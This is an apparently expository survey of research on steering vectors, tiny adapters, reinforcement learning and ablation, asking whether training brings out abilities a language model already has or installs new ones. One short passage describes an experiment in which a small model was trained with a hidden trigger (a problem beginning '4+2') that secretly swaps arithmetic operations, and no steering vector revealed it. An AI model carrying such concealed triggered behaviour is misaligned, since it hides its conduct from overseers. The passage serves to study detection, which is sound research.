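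The size of the gains is also uncertain. Accuracy on GSM8K rose and fell irregularly as the steering strength changed, so the best score across strengths will usually overstate the real improvement. The gain came from a negative multiple of the vector, which is not a problem because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

### Training a vector on the score

A vector made by comparing two sets of activations is useful only if the comparison happens to pick out something that improves answers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a vector directly on the score. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

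They drew 16 attempts at each problem and weighted each attempt by

a = r − b

where r is the attempt's reward and b is the average reward of all the attempts at that problem. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Then b = 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training moves the vector so as to make the first kind more probable and the second kind less.

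Sinii and colleagues froze every weight in the model and trained a single vector at one layer, starting from zero. They repeated this separately for each layer, which gave a close estimate of the best that adding a constant vector at each layer can achieve. Each vector had a few thousand numbers, though other researchers have trained as few as 13 parameters. Sinii and colleagues used two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks, most of which consist of competition problems.

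The table shows percentages of correct answers. "Sampled" means the program drew each token at random according to its probability, and "greedy" means it always took the most likely token. The best layer differs between columns.

| | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
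| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Vector at the best layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Training of all weights | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

On sampled answers, a single vector at the best layer closed 87% of the gap to full training for Qwen and 88% for Llama. Vectors trained at all layers together, as in an earlier paper by members of the same team, score slightly higher, at 42.9 for Qwen and 25.8 for Llama.

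However, part of the sampled gap may reflect randomness in sampling rather than mathematical ability. The top row of the table shows that switching from sampled to greedy answers, without any training, raises Qwen's score by 10.5 points and Llama's by 9.8. That is about a third of the sampled gap for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama. A solution to a competition problem may run to hundreds of tokens, and one badly sampled token can ruin it. Any training that makes the model put more probability on its top choices will therefore raise the sampled score, even if its mathematics doesn't improve. The greedy scores are a better measure, and on these the best single vectors still close 90% of the gap for Qwen and 74% for Llama.

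### The word "To"

The last-layer vector is the easiest to understand because no later layers process it. It can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely, and these are nearly the same tokens at every position. In Qwen, it still closed 51% of the sampled gap.

Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the stored vector for each token in the vocabulary to find out which tokens it makes more likely, and "To" was the closest match. They then measured how the vector changed the model's probabilities on 1,000 problems. "To" again had the largest increase, mostly as the first word of the answer.

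A vector that acts at every position can still matter mostly at the first word, because a constant push toward a token matters where the model was already close to choosing it. Suppose the vector multiplies the odds of "To" by 10. If "To" has a 10% chance of opening the answer, its chance rises to about 53%. In the middle of an equation, where its chance might be 0.001%, it rises to only 0.01%, which is too small to visibly change the output.

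Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt given to the untrained model. Its score rose by 10 to 11 points with either way of choosing tokens, about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. When tokens were sampled, this rise was more than a third of the gap between the untrained model and the fully trained one.

This is probably because "To" opens sentences such as "To solve this problem, we first find", which typically begin a worked solution. A base model has seen mathematics problems followed by many kinds of text, including bare answers, further problems and unrelated remarks. Once its response starts with "To", it continues with a worked solution. This is a clear case of eliciting an ability the model already has, since the word "To" contains no mathematics.

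### One layer earlier

The vector added at the second-to-last layer raises scores more than the last-layer vector does, and it passes through only one more layer, so Sinii and colleagues could trace how it works. They added it at different points inside the final layer and measured the score. It did about as well as a last-layer vector when they added it after the whole layer, and it kept over half of its gain when they added it between the attention heads and the MLP. Most of the rest came from a single attention head.

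This head contributed in a surprisingly simple way. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1. If the same vector s goes into the information at every position, the output is

Σ aⱼ(xⱼ + s)W = Σ aⱼxⱼW + sW

where xⱼ is what position j supplies and W is a matrix. The extra term sW is the same wherever the head looks. The vector therefore left the flow of information between words alone, and the head merely converted it into another constant, which then entered the MLP. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector directly at the point before the MLP, it scored 38.8, at least as well as the original.

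A constant vector can begin to have different effects on different problems in the MLP, because it activates units whose inputs were already close to the threshold. For example, suppose two units are active only when their input is above zero, and the vector adds 2 to both inputs. If the inputs are −1 and −5 on one problem, the first unit becomes active and the second stays off. If they are −5 and −1 on another problem, the same vector activates only the second unit.

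In Qwen, the second-to-last vector promoted "To" and had subtler effects later in the answer. It favoured words for the process of solving, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", which Sinii and colleagues suggest may stop the model from finishing too early. It also favoured line breaks and the Python comment symbol, after which the model often writes more mathematics.

Vectors at the middle layers give the best scores, but how they work is still unclear. By the time a middle-layer vector's effect reaches a later layer, it is nearly at right angles to the vector trained there, so it does not simply reproduce that later vector. At the end of the network, the effects of vectors from all the earlier layers closely resemble one another but have little in common with the effect of the last-layer vector, so the middle-layer vectors do more than make "To" more likely.

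### Llama and the relatives of Qwen

The explanation based on opening words is weaker for Llama. Its last-layer vector made "Step" more likely at the start of the answer, but it closed only 20% of the gap on sampled answers and gained almost nothing on greedy ones. In the greedy test, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector keeps acting after the first word, where it does harm. Other researchers avoid this problem by switching vectors on token by token. Llama had already been trained as an assistant, so it may have needed less help to start a worked solution.

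The team also could not explain the second-to-last vector in Llama, where no single attention head accounted for the part of the gain that bypassed the MLP test. Even within Qwen, the choice of layer can greatly affect the score. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 scored about 21 on sampled answers, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. The team traced the drop to a rescaling step at the start of layer 25, which weakened the vectors' effect.

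If a vector contained mathematical skill in a general form, it should help closely related models. Sinii and colleagues tested this by transferring vectors at all layers between models of the same family and size. They divided the resulting gain by the gain from the receiving model's own vectors, so 1 means equally good and 0 means no effect.

- From the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to its assistant version, the gain was 0.94.
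- From the Llama base model to its assistant version, it was 0.74, but in the opposite direction it was only 0.28.
- From the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant to the mathematics model, it was 0.05.
- From that mathematics model to the assistant, it was −0.34, so the vectors made the assistant worse.

Sinii and colleagues emphasise that most transfers helped, which suggests that further training leaves many useful directions in place. But vectors from the family's specialist mathematics model made the assistant model worse at mathematics. This is easier to explain if the vectors trigger mechanisms specific to a model's weights than if they carry the skill themselves.

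### Function vectors

Function vectors are the clearest cases of a vector selecting a task. A language model given the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small", followed by "tall", will usually continue with "short". It infers the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning. A function vector is an attempt to compress the examples into a single vector, so that the model performs the task when given "tall" alone.

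*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a function vector, a method from Todd and colleagues (2024). The method first records the average output of every attention head on prompts with ten examples of the task. It then gives the model prompts whose examples are randomly paired and therefore useless, and replaces one head's output with its recorded average. If this helps the model find the right answer, the head carries information about the task. The function vector is the sum of the recorded averages for the most helpful heads. A simpler alternative, the task vector, is the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with examples, which replaces the activation in a prompt without them.

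A function vector for capital cities is the same for every country. When the model is given "Japan" and answers "Tokyo", the vector specifies the relation and the model's weights supply the city. With a vector for translation into French, the model would answer "Japon" instead.

Todd and colleagues tested only a few models, which left open how dependable these vectors are. Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks that included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared accuracy with the vector and no examples to accuracy with five examples and no vector. The table gives the percentage of combinations that passed each level.

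| | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the middle row shows best-case results, because Da Silva and colleagues searched over the layer, the strength and the number of heads, and kept the best result for every combination. They found no pattern in the models' architecture that explained which models responded. The number of heads needed was also unpredictable. In GPT-J, one of the models that Todd and colleagues used, performance levels off after about 10 heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

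The five-example score shows that the model can do the task despite these failures. A constant vector may fail to bring out an ability that a few lines of text bring out easily, so when steering doesn't improve a model's mathematics, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Mack and Turner ran into a similar limit. They trained a small model to swap addition and multiplication in its working whenever a problem began with 4+2, then searched for a vector that would reveal this behavior. They did not find one, although the behavior was certainly in the weights.

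### Why some behaviours resist steering

Tan and colleagues found that, for some behaviours, steering backfires on a sizeable share of questions. Braun looked for the causes of such failures in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's attitudes and personality. For each behaviour, Braun made a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Braun measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, so a negative change means steering backfired on that question.

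Braun found that the differences between the paired activations predict how well steering works. If the differences point in similar directions, their average represents them well. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a mean of (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with each of them is 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For (1, 5) and (1, −5), the mean is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.20. This second mean leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in either pair, so adding it will do little or do the wrong thing.

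Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the vector. Changing the format of the training prompts changed the vector's direction but usually didn't affect how well it worked. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

All of this concerns dispositions, but it suggests a difficulty for abilities too. The difference between a right and a wrong solution in geometry may have little in common with the difference in algebra, and an average over both could resemble neither. A broad ability would then be a bad target for difference-of-means vectors. Sinii and colleagues avoided the averaging by training a vector directly on the score, which searches for one that helps across problems. The resulting vector may work by promoting an opening word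 that suits geometry and algebra equally.

### Vectors against prompts

If a vector mostly triggers what a model can already do, a well-chosen prompt should be competitive with it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the assistant versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its reply to an unrelated instruction. The test used 500 concepts for each of four layers.

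A judge model gave every reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings using their harmonic mean, so a low rating on any of the three greatly reduces the score. A reply rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, even though it clearly expresses the concept.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. Only one vector method, which Wu and colleagues designed themselves, came close. Difference of means was among the best methods for *detecting* a concept in the activations but was not competitive at steering. A prompt has the advantage that attention heads can use it selectively at every layer and position, while a constant vector applies the same push whether or not the concept fits.

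AxBench measures whether a model mentions given concepts, so a method could do badly on it and still be good at raising mathematics scores. Sinii and colleagues' experiment with "To" is more relevant, but a one-word prompt is hardly the strongest alternative to a vector. The prompt raised Qwen's sampled score to about 25, while the best single vector raised it to 40.

Because the vector is the same for every problem, it can only select among computations that the network already has. The remaining 15 points must therefore come from the weights too.

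This leaves open whether the model already had the capability. If a well-designed prompt could also raise Qwen's score to 40, the vector has elicited an existing capability. Otherwise, it has combined mechanisms already in the network into a new capability.

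## How much of a reasoning model can be rebuilt from small changes

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. This training usually starts from a base model and greatly improves its scores on mathematics. It could do this by eliciting ability the base model already had, or by building new computations into the weights.

Test scores can't show whether training brought out an ability the base model already had or installed a new one, because scores rise in both cases. But the two explanations predict different results in other tests. If the base model already had the ability, a very small change should bring it out, even when the training signal contains little information about mathematics. The unchanged base model should also succeed occasionally, given enough attempts. If training installed the ability, the base model should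 keep failing, and teaching it should take a larger change or a more informative signal. It is also possible that the base model has all the parts of a skill and training connects them.

### A base model with a few switches

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild nine reasoning models, each from its base model and a few steering vectors. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method has three stages.

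1. They collected a reasoning model's working on about 12,000 questions, averaged its activations over each sentence, and trained an SAE on the averages. The SAEs they settled on had only 5 to 15 features, so each had to sort the sentences into a few broad types. A language model then named each type from examples. The names for the largest model include "Problem Decomposition" and "Case-by-Case Evaluation".
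2. They fed the reasoning model's solutions to the base model and found the places where the base model would have chosen a different next token. They then trained one vector per type to make the base model choose the reasoning model's token at those places. A small extra network learned how strongly to apply the vectors.
3. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where both would choose the same next token, the base model writes it unaided. Where they differ, the SAE classifies the reasoning model's activation, and the program adds the vector for that type to the base model's activations before it chooses.

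The measure of success is the gap recovered:

(hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered nearly 94% of the gap between the other two. Across four pairs of base and reasoning models and three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average. They steered only about 5 to 12% of their tokens.

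In all four of these pairs, the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning (RL) on its own attempts. The method worked far less well for four models that had learned by distillation, or imitating solutions written by a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distillation, but their individual scores match that figure only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which learned first by imitation and then by RL. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

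The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model scored about 70% on GSM8K and 61% on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K, hybrid | GSM8K, reasoning model | MATH500, hybrid | MATH500, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 95.5 | 97.2 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
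| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 78.4 | 97.6 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 77.9 | 97.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. This makes sense because RL strengthens things the model sometimes does by itself, while a teacher's solutions may contain steps the student never takes. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that recovery could also be low for distilled models because the method failed to find the right vectors.

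On harder problems, the hybrids for the two larger RL-trained models also fell below the 76% average, recovering 49 to 60% of the gap on MATH500 and a second set of competition problems. The highest percentages on these tests came from the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which had gained the least from RL training, only about 10 points.

The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning model also received an instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues left out the instruction so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. However, the base model might have closed part of the gap by itself with the same instruction.

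### Who decides when to steer

The hybrid includes a complete reasoning model, which runs on every token and signals whenever the base model is about to write something different. The reasoning model is then used to choose one of 15 vectors, such as "calculate" or "split the problem up". Although the base model writes every word of the solution, the hybrid's score is little evidence of how well the base model would do without this guidance. The vectors alone do not carry the reasoning model's ability.

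A handful of vectors, applied to a small share of the tokens, could carry enough information to dictate correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue otherwise. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the program steers 60 of them. Choosing one of 15 vectors conveys up to 3.9 bits each time, or 234 bits in total, and the choice of which 60 tokens to steer conveys about 260 more. An answer that is a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10 bits. A better reason to doubt that the reasoning model is passing on answers is that the base model has no way to decode them, because the vectors are the same on every problem and each promotes a general type of step.

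The control experiments are more convincing. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on the RL-trained pairs with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500.

- With random vectors of the same length in place of the trained ones, the hybrids did worse than the unaided base models (−28% and −13%).
- With the trained vectors but a random choice among them, recovery was 20 to 28%.
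- With steering at random places, recovery was −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

So steering the base model whenever it disagrees with the reasoning model works only if the vector is of the right type. A useful further control would be to make the base model write its second-choice token at every disagreement, without any vector. If that recovered much of the gap, most of the improvement would be due to the signal from the reasoning model.

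In one worked example, the problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The 32-billion-parameter base model gets it wrong. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer of 17. Its solution doesn't include a derivation of these numbers or a proof that 17 is the maximum.

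In mathematics, the only subject tested, the base model can evidently carry out many of the individual steps. The reasoning model still determines when to calculate, check or start again. In people, this judgement is a large part of what we mean by being good at mathematics, so a model that learns only when to reason may still have learned a great deal.

### A direction that works in only one model

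*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the in-between case. It examines backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly ever backtracks. The reasoning model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

They had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to find the sentences where it backtracked. They then passed the same solutions through both models and recorded the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each of these sentences, when the model might be about to change course. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over all the solutions to get a steering vector. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

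Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model's vector hardly raised these words' scores when passed directly to the final readout, so it did not simply promote them. Vectors made from other kinds of sentence, such as deductions, had much less effect.

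The base model therefore already represented something that the reasoning model uses to trigger backtracking, and fine-tuning connected it to that behaviour. Searching the base model for a vector that causes backtracking would fail because the connection doesn't exist yet. This might help explain why Venhoff and colleagues recovered so little from distilled models.

The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the main measure counts words instead of useful backtracking. The direction was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and inactive in some where it did. Ward, Lin and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together.

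### Rank-1 adapters

A cheap way to fine-tune a model is to freeze each weight matrix W and train a small addition to it, called an adapter. The smallest ordinary kind has rank 1. It consists of two vectors, a and b, and changes the output for an input x from Wx to

Wx + (a·x)b

The adapter computes a·x, which measures how much of the direction a is in the input x, and adds that multiple of b to the output. It adds 3b when a·x is 3 and nothing when a·x is 0. A rank-1 adapter is therefore a steering vector with a built-in rule for when to apply it and how strongly. In the hybrid, the second model determined this.

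Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained 448 rank-1 LoRA adapters, one for each of the main matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as training data, and compared the resulting model with one made by training all the weights on the same data.

| | Original model | With adapters | All weights trained | Gap recovered |
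|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

This recovery is much higher than the hybrids' recovery for distilled models, even though the adapters, like those models, learned by imitation. The hybrids' low recovery may therefore be partly due to their method, which applies a few vectors at a single layer. The comparison is loose, however, because the adapters started from a model already trained as an assistant. Ward, Riechers and Shai also point out that a model trained on 1,000 solutions probably lacks some mechanisms that a larger dataset would produce.

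Adapters of this size make up less than 0.03% of the model's parameters, but that can still be several million numbers. The adapters in the MLPs contributed most of the improvement. Without them, the model did worse than the original model on one of the three benchmarks.

Each adapter has a single activation at each token, so researchers can look at what triggers it. One adapter was active on the word "Wait" and another on the numbers that mark positions in molecules. The team also tried using the adapters' directions as ordinary steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. The vectors had little effect until they were more than 50 times stronger than the adapters' usual changes, and then the model often wrote "Wait". The directions were much less useful without the adapters' rules for when to apply them.

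### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the weight update much further, to 13 numbers. A full update to a single matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million.

- Ordinary fine-tuning changes all 16 million entries.
- A rank-1 adapter trains two vectors, or 8,000 numbers.
- An earlier method, LoRA-XS, first uses a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to rewrite the matrix as a sum of channels. Each channel reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output. The method freezes the strongest channels and trains only how they mix. With two channels, that takes a 2 × 2 matrix, or 4 numbers.
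- TinyLoRA, the new method, builds this mixing matrix from fixed random matrices and trains only the weights on them. Many of the network's matrices can share the same weights.

In symbols, TinyLoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest channels of W, the P's are the fixed random matrices, and training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has 196 suitable matrices. Dividing them into 13 groups with one trained number each, for example, gives 13 numbers in all. At two bytes each, they take up 26 bytes.

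Morris and colleagues used RL to train these numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model scored 76% before training, 91% with 13 numbers, and 95% with 120. But a table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure taken from other researchers, and 91.8% with 13 numbers. The gain from 13 numbers is either 15 points or less than 4, depending on the baseline.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that the smaller figure is closer to the truth. It repeated this kind of training on ten models and found that Qwen's 7-billion-parameter assistant model gained little from updates of any size. Even ordinary adapters added only 2.9 points on competition problems from MATH-500. Morris and colleagues report a gain of 10 points on the same benchmark from training 13 numbers, so their baseline may well be too low.

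The evidence from base models is better. On Qwen2.5-7B, Kulkarni and colleagues gained 6.9 points on MATH-500 by training 4 numbers with RL and 16.9 points by training 256, while an ordinary adapter with 81 million numbers gained 28.5. They also replaced RL with a search program, which tried settings of the 4 numbers, scored each on a sample of problems and used the scores to choose the next settings. This gained 10.3 points, and it is hard to describe such a search as teaching the model mathematics.

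However, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with 4 or fewer adjustable numbers. These models may have less ability to elicit, or so few random directions may have missed it by chance.

Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues' imitation-trained model scored 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that imitation needs larger updates because the model has to absorb more information. In RL, the only information about the task is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt, or 90,000 bits for 7,500 problems with 4 attempts each, repeated 3 times. Details that don't affect whether an answer is right occur in good and bad attempts alike, so their effects tend to cancel.

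A model trained by imitation has to copy every token, including the teacher's phrasing and layout, because the training doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter from the rest. If each token in a 100-token solution carried only one bit of new information, 7,500 solutions would contain 750,000 bits. A tiny update would use most of its capacity on style. This explanation is plausible but untested. The solutions came from outside the model, and imitating its own correct solutions might take a much smaller update.

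### What 26 bytes can hold

The size of the update also supports a more general argument. Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, which can distinguish at most 2²⁰⁸ different updates. This allows an enormous number of choices but almost no storage. Typed out as plain text,

x=(-b+sqrt(b^2-4ac))/(2a)

takes 25 bytes, so one solution of the quadratic equation would nearly fill the update. Solving a word problem requires understanding English, deciding which operations to use and carrying them out. No procedure for all of that fits into 26 bytes, so it must come from the other 15 billion bytes of the model.

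No other part of TinyLoRA could supply the procedure. The channels come from the model's own weights, and the random matrices are fixed before training. Morris and colleagues also chose the best of seven learning rates, but that choice adds less than 3 bits of information.

A telephone number works in a similar way. Ten digits can get you a doctor's advice, but they contain no medical knowledge. They are useful only because the doctor and the telephone network already exist, and the same digits might reach a bakery in another country.

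As with the constant vectors trained by RL, the update might still have combined existing mechanisms into a new capability. Similarly, a computer that has routines for sorting and for dropping duplicates could follow the 26-character instruction "sort, then drop duplicates" even if it had never run the two together.

The argument is also much weaker for larger updates. A steering vector of 4,000 numbers takes up 8,000 bytes, the size of a few pages of text, which is enough to hold a simple procedure. The rank-1 adapters could take up nearly 20 million bytes, several times the size of the complete works of Shakespeare, so we can infer almost nothing from their size about whether they elicit a capability or install one. These sizes are upper limits on what training stored, since it may use only a fraction of the space.

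### Many attempts

If RL only elicits, a base model should be able to solve the same problems as its reasoning model when it gets enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, and RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 99.4% to 50% if the model gets 100 attempts and needs only one to succeed.

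In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

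With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. It had produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. By contrast, a distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, which fits the view that distillation adds abilities the base model lacks.

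These results show that the base models could sometimes produce the right reasoning, but one success in hundreds of attempts hardly counts as a capability. RL may also have improved the individual steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,250 attempts. At 97% per step, it will succeed more than half the time. A pass@k test with enough attempts would count the problem as solvable even before this improvement, although the model has become much better at every step.

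By contrast, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over the originals for up to 16 attempts, and suggests that Qwen had acquired new reasoning patterns. But 16 attempts are too few to tell whether the originals would catch up, since the base models in the other experiments often needed far more.

The history of Go is a better reason to think that longer RL could install new abilities. Programs trained by RL discovered strategies by themselves and surpassed human players. Yue and colleagues mention this precedent and leave open whether scaling up RL would take language models beyond their base models. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, results improved slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. They tested open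 models with the amounts of RL common in early 2025, and much longer training could have a different effect.

### Random rewards

The extreme case of the counting argument is RL that rewards attempts at random, so the training signal contains no information about mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Whatever improved the score under random rewards must therefore have been in the model already.

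RL may have elicited memorized test answers rather than an ability to reason. When researchers gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

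Other researchers blame clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. Clipping may bias otherwise random updates towards what the model already tends to write, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Critics reply that the bias is too small and that the strength of the starting model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. It also disputes the contamination explanation, because none of the paper's datasets appear in the published list of Qwen's training sources. That does not rule out copies of the problems elsewhere on the web.

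Some of the gain may reflect an artificially low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowers the base model's scores, so its score at the start of training probably understates its ability. Training with random rewards helped the assistant version of the same model only slightly, and it had little effect on Llama or even made it worse.

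In all these explanations, the outcome depends on what the model has already learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this with two versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. One came from the end of its main training, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens, an increase of about 0.1%. Both received the same written attempts and the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed, so the difference must have come from the models' weights.

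Contamination weakens much of the evidence for eliciting *reasoning*. The most striking results, including those from the hybrids, the tiny updates and the constant vectors trained by RL, come from Qwen models on well-known mathematics benchmarks, which Qwen may have seen in training. The hybrid's sudden choice of 8, −8 and 1 in the problem about ax² + bx + c may have been a good guess or recalled from training. The second competition set used to test the hybrids shares no problems with MATH500, but it comes from the same public collection, so Qwen may have seen it too.

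The pass@k results in programming are harder to dismiss, because they include 279 problems that appeared between August 2024 and January 2025, which the models had much less opportunity to memorise. There too, the models caught up with their RL-trained versions after enough attempts.

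## What removing parts of a network shows about abilities

A small change that raises a model's score leaves most of the weights unchanged, so it reveals little about which weights produce the ability. Researchers can investigate this by removing parts of the network and testing what the model can no longer do. If removing one part eliminated only the model's ability to do mathematics, that ability would be separable from the others.

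### Necessary, sufficient and selective

It is easy to confuse three claims about a part of a network and an ability.

- The part is **necessary** if the model loses the ability without it.
- The part is **sufficient** if the model keeps the ability when only that part still works.
- The part is **selective** if removing it harms this ability and leaves the others as they were.

Here are invented scores for one part in each of three networks. Each intact network scores 80 on both mathematics and translation.

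| | Mathematics without the part | Translation without the part | Mathematics with only the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In network 1, the part is necessary for mathematics but not selective, perhaps because it processes the text of the question. In network 2, the part is necessary and selective but not sufficient, perhaps because it processes numerals, which don't occur in the translation test. In network 3, the part is sufficient but not necessary, because the network has a second complete mechanism for mathematics.

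A drop in only one score can also mislead, because some abilities are more fragile than others. Even a small error makes an exact calculation wrong, so almost any damage might harm calculation before it harms reading. To rule this out, researchers can look for a second part whose removal harms reading but not calculation. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

### Five heads out of 1,024

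In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for attention heads necessary for particular abilities. They removed a head by setting its output to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark, and choosing the five most important heads one after another takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues used 100 runs by removing heads in random groups.

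In each run, they removed about 2% of the heads, or 20, and scored the model on 100 problems from GSM8K. They then fitted the equation

score ≈ b + (sum of xⱼ over the removed heads)

where b is the score of the intact model and xⱼ is the effect of removing head j. A hundred scores can't determine 1,024 effects, so the fitting method, the Lasso, also penalises the total size of the effects. This sets most of them to zero.

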